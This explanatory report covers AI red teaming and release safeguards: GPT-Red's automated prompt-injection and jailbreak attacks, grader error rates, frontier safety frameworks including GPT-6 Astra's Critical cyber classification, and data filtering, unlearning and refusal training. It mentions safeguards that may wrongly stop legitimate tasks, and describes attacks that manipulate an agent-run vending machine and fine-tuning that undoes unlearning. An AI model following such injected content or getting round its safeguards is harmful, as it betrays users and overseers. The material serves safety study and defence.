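Software also checked that each attack stayed within the threat model. For example, GPT-Red could edit one search result that an outsider might control, but not the user's instructions. An attack that broke these rules received no credit. Without such checks, an attacker could score well with attacks that no real adversary could carry out.

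OpenAI reports in its announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of a set of prompt-injection scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human red teamers. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. Part of its lead probably came from testing draft attacks on the target, since GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched the human red teamers with a single attempt and did much better when it could test drafts. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to generate training material for its public models but keeps it inside the company because it would be useful to criminals.

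### How graders score a response

Ordinary code can check whether some attacks succeeded. If the goal is to make a model reveal a PIN, a program can search the response for the PIN. Most harmful help can't be checked this way, so developers write a rubric, a set of criteria that a person or model applies. A rubric may use a yes-or-no question or a scale. For GPT-Red's jailbreak training, the rubric measured how close a response came to the most harmful possible answer. The developers also rejected attacks in which the prompt already contained the forbidden material and the model only had to translate it, since the answer would give the user nothing new of substance.

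Scoring responses on a scale requires choosing the level at which they count as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of model graders, uses five levels, from outright refusal to full compliance, and counts the third level, partial compliance with caveats, and everything above it as harmful. Raising that threshold by one level would lower every success rate in the study, even though the responses would be the same.

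A single score also doesn't show whether the request or the answer was dangerous. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers, scores the two separately. Its graders first rate the request without looking at the response, because a harmless answer can make a request look innocent. They then rate the response's uplift, meaning how much closer it brings the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. Working code provides more uplift than an explanation of an attack, because the user still has to find a target but no longer has to write the code.

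The two scores together set the severity of a finding. A working scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a victim. Scale AI scores the whole conversation, since an attacker may obtain a tool in pieces that each look harmless. Separate scores also reveal over-refusal, where the model fails by refusing a legitimate request.

### How often graders agree with people

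On straightforward tests, model graders can come close to human graders. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compares the two on 300 responses to harmful questions in ten languages. People marked 136 as unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150. Totals can be similar even when graders disagree on individual responses, because a response wrongly marked unsafe cancels out one wrongly marked safe.

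Graders do much worse on responses that an automated search has selected. *A Coin Flip for Safety* ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models and kept the responses that one grader had flagged as harmful. Human labelers then rated 6,642 of them. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other graders performed only slightly better than chance. Averaging their scores did not solve the problem, because nearly all the graders made the same mistake on some requests.

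That test is deliberately hard. It leaves out plain refusals, which make up most responses and which any grader should recognize, so a grader would be more accurate across a whole exercise. But an automated loop searches for high-scoring responses, and the ones it brings to a red team's attention are hard to grade.

The choice of grader can therefore change a result substantially. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a test set of multi-turn jailbreaks, two recent graders gave success rates that differed by about 30 percent on each of two small models. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a study of a defense against such attacks, finds only moderate agreement between graders and reports its results under several of them. Srivastava and colleagues cite an experiment in which small changes to the style of responses raised a grader's miss rate for harmful answers by as much as 24 percentage points.

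Even human labels have limits. The labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether a model had tried to comply, so they could count malicious code as harmful even if it would not run. This is a reasonable way to test refusals, but it doesn't measure uplift.

### How grader errors distort a low success rate

Grading errors matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose a team makes 10,000 attempts and uses a grader that catches 90 percent of harmful responses but wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones.

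| True success rate | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 47.5% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 5.9% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 498 | 5.4% |

The reported success rate is nearly right when half the attacks work, but almost six times too high when only 1 percent work. At 1 percent, 10,000 attacks produce 100 harmful responses and 9,900 harmless ones, so the grader's false alarms far outnumber its correct flags. If the developer then halves the true rate, the reported rate barely changes. Switching to a grader that wrongly flags 4 percent of harmless responses would lower the reported rate more, from 5.9 to 4.9 percent, without making the model any safer.

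*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for false alarms by multiplying the reported rate by the share of flags that are right. At a true rate of 1 percent, 90 of the 585 flags are right, and the correction gives 0.9 percent because it misses the 10 harmful responses that the grader never flagged. The correction also requires human labels for the same attack and target, since the study found that graders' accuracy changed with both. For a well-guarded model, people can often read every flagged response and a sample of the others instead of reading all 10,000.

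### From one attempt to many

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. When attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 1 percent and *k* is 100, the chance that every attempt fails is about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent, as given earlier. With 300 attempts, that chance rises to about 95 percent.

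The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. A grader that wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless responses has a 99.4 percent chance of flagging at least one in 100 independent attempts, even if the target never gives harmful help. This helps explain why one attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* appeared the most effective in one comparison but had the lowest success rate after correction for false alarms. The attack makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request and counts a single flagged response as success. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first.

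Real attempts are not independent, and this can raise or lower the chance that later ones succeed. An attacker learns from failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same number of queries, an attacking model broke the target more often when it could revise one attack in sequence than when it made separate attempts.

Near-copies have the opposite effect because they tend to fail together. Suppose one request in a hundred always gets harmful help and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1 percent, but repeating a randomly chosen request 100 times still has only a 1 percent chance of working, not the 63 percent the formula gives. A developer can also close an attacker's account or repair the weakness partway through. The formula therefore shows why low success rates can still matter, but it is a poor way to predict what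 a particular attacker will achieve. Srivastava and colleagues add that the success rate may change between sessions, and suggest averaging repeated runs.

### What automation covers and what it misses

Automation is most useful for work that people would find slow and repetitive. It can try many wordings of a known attack, estimate how often a failure occurs and rerun the whole set after each repair. Srivastava and colleagues, who reviewed research from 2022 to 2025, conclude that automation also exposes weaknesses that manual and fixed tests miss, particularly in long conversations, in languages other than English and in systems that handle images or sound.

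Producing attacks in many languages is easier than grading the answers. In the study of ten languages, two model graders also scored the same model's responses. Their totals were nearly identical in English, but in Swahili one marked 94 responses as invalid and the other 71. The review finds that developers build most safety filters and graders mainly from English data, so an automated test can include a language but score its responses inaccurately.

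New kinds of harm are a more basic problem, because someone has to think of a harm before writing the goal and grading rule that the loop needs. A model can extend a list of goals, but it works from examples people have given it. The Atlas attacker invented new strategies, but it used them to pursue kinds of harm its developers already had in mind. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that people may still find situations or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

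Specialist judgment is also hard to automate, because a model grader can misjudge a technical answer in the same ways an untrained tester can. Srivastava and colleagues recommend regular human checks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) notes that as models improve, reviewers need more expertise to judge their answers, which makes these checks harder.

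Systems with several parts are hard to test because the harm may not appear in any one response. An agent might store a malicious instruction in its memory and act on it in a later session, so the grader has to follow the agent's actions over time. Software can handle some of these cases. GPT-Red attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for the same price, and canceled another customer's order. But GPT-Red's developers had given it those three objectives, a description of the machine and a simulation for practice. Microsoft's testers discovered outdated video software in one of the company's services, which a loop that only sends text to a model would not have found.

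Srivastava and colleagues recommend relying mainly on automated tests and reserving human experts for the most complex or novel attacks. This is a sensible division of labor, but their review offers little direct evidence for it. They searched for open-access computer science papers in English and did not compare what people and software find when attacking the same systems. OpenAI made this comparison between GPT-Red and human red teamers, but only in scenarios where someone had already chosen the goal and the place to attack.

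## How developers decide which safeguards a model needs before release

A red team can show that a model gives dangerous help, but the developer must decide how much protection the model needs and whether to release it. Large developers publish their rules for these decisions in frontier safety frameworks, which mostly follow the same two steps. The developer first tests whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, the developer adds the safeguards it has promised for that level and judges whether the remaining risk, called residual risk, is low enough to accept.

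Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and the frameworks have become a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. One element they share, according to METR, is a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the matching safeguards are ready. Choosing thresholds in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away an awkward test result when a launch is due.

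### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, covers only severe harm. By the company's definition, that means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Ordinary fraud and harassment fall far below that threshold, and OpenAI handles them through other parts of its safety work.

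OpenAI sets thresholds for a capability only if it meets five conditions. The capability must have a plausible route to a harm, and the company must be able to measure progress along that route. The harm must be severe, must not have been possible with the tools of 2021, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas currently qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is not mainly a misuse concern. Nuclear weapons do not qualify, partly because nobody can fully study the risk without classified information. OpenAI also removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now relies on usage rules and investigations against influence operations.

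| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

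OpenAI rates a model's capability as High if it makes an existing kind of severe harm significantly more likely, and as Critical if it creates a new kind of severe harm with no ready precedent. For the High threshold in biology, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so it cannot lower the measured uplift by pointing to a rival's model that gives the same help.

A High model needs misuse safeguards only before release, although OpenAI protects it against theft during development. A Critical model needs misuse safeguards during development too, because an insider or a thief could misuse it before release. OpenAI also promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

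### From test scores to a threshold decision

Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a new level. Testers approximate what a skilled attacker could extract by using a version of the model that almost never refuses, with its most powerful settings and the best available supporting software. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

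Staff compile the scores in a Capabilities Report. If the scores are inconclusive, the company can order a "deep dive", which may include red teaming by specialists, laboratory studies or tests by outside organizations.

Choosing the score involves a good deal of judgment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a new biology test in which a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments it has not seen. OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.42, and a version trained not to refuse scored 0.45. The company retired an older biology test partly because a label its designers had left in the software let some versions of the model work out how many correct answers each question had.

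Testing a powerful model with reduced safeguards is itself risky, as OpenAI's security incident in July 2026 showed, so developers need to contain these tests as carefully as they protect the product.

### Judging the residual risk

Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI's staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways someone could cause severe harm through the planned release, matches each one to safeguards, gives evidence of how well those safeguards work, and estimates the residual risk.

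OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument that a malicious user will not succeed:

- *Robustness*: the user can't get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks. Evidence includes how much effort red teamers needed to break it.
- *Usage monitoring*: some users may get help, but the company will stop them before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. Here the company has to measure how quickly its reviewers act, and how many accounts a red teamer can open without being noticed.
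- *Trust-based access*: the people who can reach the capability are unlikely to misuse it. A gradual release to wider groups, with close monitoring for abuse, can test this.

Strength in one of these arguments can make up for weakness in another.

Before 2025, OpenAI judged safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place. It now calls that approach flawed and instead assesses how well each safeguard works.

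The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has to announce the change, establish that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. This makes some sense, because strict safeguards on one model achieve less when attackers can use another. But if every company followed the same rule, the least careful developer would lower the standard for all of them.

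### Who has the final say

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company, reviews both reports. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. Its recommendation is not binding. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any residual risk.

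OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can make a decision without waiting for the group. The main check is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive details.

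The quality of these decisions depends on who does the assessments, which outsiders have had trouble finding out. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Astra, the first Critical model

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, with or without safeguards. By February 2026, it was releasing a model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level in Astra, a model still in development. It confirmed the classification on September 1 and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

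#### The evidence

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI gave this score little weight because Astra's training data probably included some of the flaws. In one task, the model failed to use the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different one it recalled. The company therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unreported flaws.

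The strongest evidence came from longer tests against widely used software. Experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some standard tools, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the public version. In a separate test, it found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain full control within 12 hours.

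Results from Irregular, an outside security company, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and that Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", while the published evidence of success against such systems mainly covers one browser and one operating system. OpenAI seems to have erred on the side of caution given this uncertainty.

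#### Safeguards during development

After the August announcement, OpenAI immediately paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, encrypted the model's files and extended automatic monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the July security incident, and it held back its largest training run until August 28. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

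It is harder to say whether this amounted to the promised halt. The 2025 framework gives example safeguards only for High models, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model became Critical. On August 18, OpenAI already had a model that was probably Critical but was still planning that update, and some Astra training and evaluation continued under the new controls. Its August and September posts described these controls one at a time, without a general standard for Critical models that outsiders could use to check them, though one could argue that the controls themselves specified the safeguards missing from the framework.

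#### Safeguards against misuse

Before release, OpenAI had to show that malicious users could not use Astra to develop attacks on unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to run whole operations against well-defended targets. It trained the model to refuse more reliably. On a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favors Astra, because attacking models had written the jailbreaks to defeat earlier GPT models. But half of the jailbreaks came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so memorizing familiar attacks does not fully explain the improvement.

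For accounts that looked risky, OpenAI used stricter refusal rules and had its monitors use evidence from more than one conversation. It kept the classifiers it had introduced with GPT-5.6 and ran automated attacks on the whole system again. One part of this automated red teaming used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time. The attacks found new jailbreaks that produced help with attack code, which OpenAI says it addressed. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

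The Safety Advisory Group then made its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI published only a summary of the Safeguards Report, not the full version, which contains details that could help attackers. The summary gives test results but not what result would have been too poor for release.

#### The effect on release

The classification delayed Astra and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. OpenAI also warned that the resulting safeguards could mistakenly slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

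Astra reached the public less than four weeks after OpenAI's first warning. That is quick for a new class of risk, though the company had been strengthening its cybersecurity safeguards with each release since February. Later in September, it released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It classed both as High, so it gave them the safeguards it had built for the GPT-5.6 models.

### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

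Like OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level would require. The company rewrote the policy in early 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has been in effect since July 8. Two kinds of document are now central to the policy: a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for the company's safety work, and periodic Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Thresholds still have a role, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers updated ones for automated AI research and for help with new biological and chemical weapons.

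In February 2026, Anthropic set a roadmap goal of building an internal red-teaming method that could match all the participants in its bug bounty together. The bounty pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks, and the goal applied to the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounty results. Outsiders can check whether a company has met a goal like this, but meeting it does not by itself determine whether a particular model is safe to release.

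Outside readers disagreed about Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on, and that the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility. GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments on paper that it won't follow, but adds that the value of the change will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

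A fixed rule is useful to outsiders only if the company will follow it even when that is against its interests. A flexible policy avoids empty promises but gives outsiders less to hold the company to. Outside review can partly make up for this. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. OpenAI's framework allows its Safety Advisory Group to seek independent opinions but does not require it.

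On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This went further than OpenAI did with Astra, which it delayed and then released with restrictions. But a company's leaders can end a voluntary pause whenever they want. Alongside the announcement, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

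Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, and the company uses "early warning" evaluations to alert it before a model reaches one. Under the version published in September 2025, a model that reaches a relevant level needs a safety case before an external launch. A safety case is a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

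### What outside assessors criticize

Critics of these frameworks have focused on the second step, the judgment about residual risk. OpenAI's thresholds are fairly specific, but it requires a High model's safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls this standard "super vague". It describes the general direction of the misuse safeguards as good but says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. It also says the security principles OpenAI lists are too general for anyone to evaluate the company's security.

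The objection is serious. One company could call a filter that stops 90 percent of dangerous requests sufficient, and another could say the same of one that stops 99.9 percent. Without a number, or at least a description of a failing result, the framework offers no way to settle the disagreement. The Future of Life Institute found that some frameworks also leave it unclear who decides, which makes the problem worse.

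Developers have reasons not to set one maximum failure rate for all releases. Safeguards interact, and a failure rate that would be intolerable in a public chatbot might be harmless in a product with 50 verified users. OpenAI describes its examples of safeguards as illustrations, not a checklist. A developer could still state a separate limit for each release and explain the choice.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would be as rigorous as the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, and the proposal concerns training more than release.

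### OpenAI's second framework and the laws behind it

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements. The framework defines harm as a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. Its threshold for deaths is much lower than the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework.

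OpenAI's new framework sorts capabilities into three tiers. In cybersecurity, a Tier 1 model offers help equivalent to public resources or assists with known methods of attack. In biology, it gives little advantage over a search engine, or modest help to people who are already experts. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the earlier High and Critical thresholds in these areas almost word for word. OpenAI has lowered the amount of harm that counts without lowering the capability needed to reach a higher tier, even though a less capable model could presumably contribute to a smaller disaster.

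The document also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, and loss of control over a model. The Preparedness Framework treats these subjects differently or leaves them out. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing beforehand.

If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company records its reasons and the circumstances that might invalidate them. It has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. The framework does not quantify acceptable risk, so the criticism of the older document also applies to it.

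OpenAI wrote the framework with two sets of rules in mind. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers must also publish a transparency report on the models the law covers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognized way to show that it meets the EU AI Act. The Act's obligations for such models began to apply in August 2025. Under the code, OpenAI documents its risk assessments in a report on each covered model and considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It also reviews the framework at least once a year and publishes material changes within 30 days.

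New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and could be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at about the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

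These rules let developers decide much of the substance. OpenAI meets the Californian and European requirements with tiers it wrote itself, and its executives judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The public currently sees only a summary of reports like the one on Astra's safeguards. The Illinois audits could bring more outside scrutiny to these judgments, depending on how much access auditors get.

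## Safeguards built in during training

If a red team finds that a model can explain how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily, the developer can try to keep that knowledge out of the model, for example by training a new version without the relevant research papers, or it can train the existing model to withhold it. The advantage of keeping the knowledge out is that a jailbreak, which may get past a refusal, can't extract a fact the model never learned. Refusal training costs much less, though, and a developer can repeat it many times on the same model.

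### Filtering the training data

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before the model is trained on them. The main practical difficulty is that a training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents. That is too many for experts to read, and running a large model over all of them would be expensive.

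O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a cheaper filter for knowledge related to biological weapons. It works in two steps:

1. Software searches every document for technical terms that a language model has collected from 24,453 biology documents. About 92 percent of the documents in the main training set contained too few of these terms to raise concern, so they stayed in without further checks.
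2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, reads the rest. It separates ordinary biology from the dangerous subject, and the software discards any document that scores above a set threshold.

The whole process used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text each, varying how they filtered the data. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, or 8.4 percent of the main training set. The researchers then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about background knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer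 from the options alone. They also ran a version that hid the options, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects matched those of the unfiltered model.

The researchers then attacked the models with fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They used about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered subject. The filtered models resisted the attack for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

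O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Their own attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. They think a shortage of good training material would be a bigger obstacle for an attacker, since WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on its data and questions, which cover only a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. The models were also weak for their size, and multiple-choice questions don't show whether someone could carry out a real project.

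### Removing knowledge after training

A developer that discovers dangerous knowledge in a model after training cannot filter the data without retraining the model from scratch. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge from the finished model instead. One common method, RMU, uses extra training to push the model's internal activity toward random noise when the text concerns the dangerous subject, while leaving its activity on other subjects unchanged. Circuit breaking also scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous text. O'Brien and colleagues found that it did about as well as filtering before any fine-tuning.

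According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer can consistently undo existing unlearning methods, even when the training text is harmless. When they fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking rapidly stopped working, but the filtered models showed no more dangerous knowledge than before. The knowledge had evidently survived circuit breaking, since Wikipedia articles on unrelated subjects could hardly have supplied it. The Frontier Model Forum still classes unlearning as exploratory and warns that a model may also infer the missing facts from related ones it has kept.

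### Finer filters and active suppression

Discarding whole documents wastes useful text, since an article about farming may mention a disease in only one sentence. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore filters individual tokens. The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because the models they trained were too small to learn much about real weapons. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document, and the researchers either replaced them with blanks or left them visible but stopped the model from learning to predict them.

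The largest model trained using blanks, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging, but commercial models can be hundreds of times larger than the ones in this experiment.

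In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to document filtering. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then used part of it to make the model worse at predicting medical text, with one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need to fine-tune the model until it predicted medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. The table gives their results for a model with about 1 billion parameters.

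| Safeguard | Fine-tuning text needed (tokens) | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 times |
| Document filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20.4 times |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by only about three in the smallest model, so suppression's advantage also grew with model size. It damaged the model's knowledge of biology slightly more than document filtering alone did. The barrier is still low in absolute terms, since two million tokens is roughly the length of fifteen books and about one ten-thousandth of the text used to pretrain the model.

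That figure is much smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether much larger models could answer questions on a narrow subject, while *DETER* measured how soon small models could predict ordinary medical papers. Unlearning did poorly in both. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning undid unlearning much sooner than it undid filtering, and in *DETER*, unlearning added far less protection to a filtered model than suppression did. *Deep Ignorance* also tested teaching a model false information about biological threats. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores.

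### What filtering cannot keep out

Much dangerous knowledge is also useful. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of data on pathogens and biological sequences, which help a model assist with vaccine development but could also help someone modify a pathogen. A more accurate classifier wouldn't solve this, because the same document serves both purposes. A model can also combine harmless material in harmful ways. For instance, it might apply general optimization techniques to ordinary chemistry and help with a dangerous synthesis that none of its training documents described.

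Users can supply information that was filtered out of the training data, either directly or through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer. The filtered models performed well. Circuit breaking reduced their ability to use the abstracts, so it can complement filtering. However, no combination of safeguards resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers note that people who can find the right document with a search tool could also read it themselves, which limits the model's uplift. That is least reassuring when the document is hard to understand and the model can explain it.

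An attacker who has the withheld data can also restore the missing knowledge by training the model on it. *Deep Ignorance* concerned models of ordinary text, but some of the most relevant biology tools are trained on protein sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering made a 3-billion-parameter model worse at tasks involving viruses, but that further training on the withheld data left no measurable gap. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) adds that even removing all the harmful data does not guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn the subject.

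Filtering also seems to work better for removing factual knowledge than for preventing harmful tendencies. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to jailbreak than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can be abusive without specialized knowledge. Developers therefore have to rely on training the model's behavior to prevent most everyday misuse, such as harassment or fraud.

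### Teaching a model to refuse

Developers use three main kinds of training signal. Suppose a user asks for a message that impersonates a bank to collect customers' passwords.

| Method | What a training example contains | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples | The request and a good reply, which declines and offers advice on spotting such messages | The wording of the good reply, which becomes more likely |
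| Preferences | The request and several replies that people or an AI model have rated | A higher reward for the kind of reply the raters preferred |
| Written rules | The request, the model's own reply and the developer's rule on fraud | A reward based on an AI judge's view of whether the reply follows the rule |

Training on example refusals is the simplest method, but the model only learns to imitate the replies it is shown. Training on people's preferences between replies lets the model learn from its own attempts, including bad ones. Since people can't rate the millions of replies a model produces in training, the developer usually trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. Written rules reduce the need for human ratings and are easier to update. Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's deliberative alignment both use AI systems to produce training feedback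 from written principles. Most developers combine these methods.

*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes how Microsoft AI, Microsoft's in-house AI group, trained safeguards into a reasoning model it built from scratch. The developers sorted safety-related requests into two groups. The model should refuse harmful requests completely, or decline the unsafe part and help with the rest. It should help with borderline requests, which touch on a sensitive subject but have a legitimate answer. AI judges then scored each reply on whether it followed the safety policy, helped as much as it should have and had the right tone. Replies therefore lost points for refusing needlessly as well as for helping too much with a harmful request.

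Averaging these scores with the reward model's rating could have given a dangerous answer a decent reward, so Microsoft AI gave any reply that broke the safety policy the lowest possible reward, whatever its other qualities. In one check, 87.8 percent of the replies that broke the policy still received at least 3 out of 5 from the reward model, presumably because they were otherwise helpful or well written.

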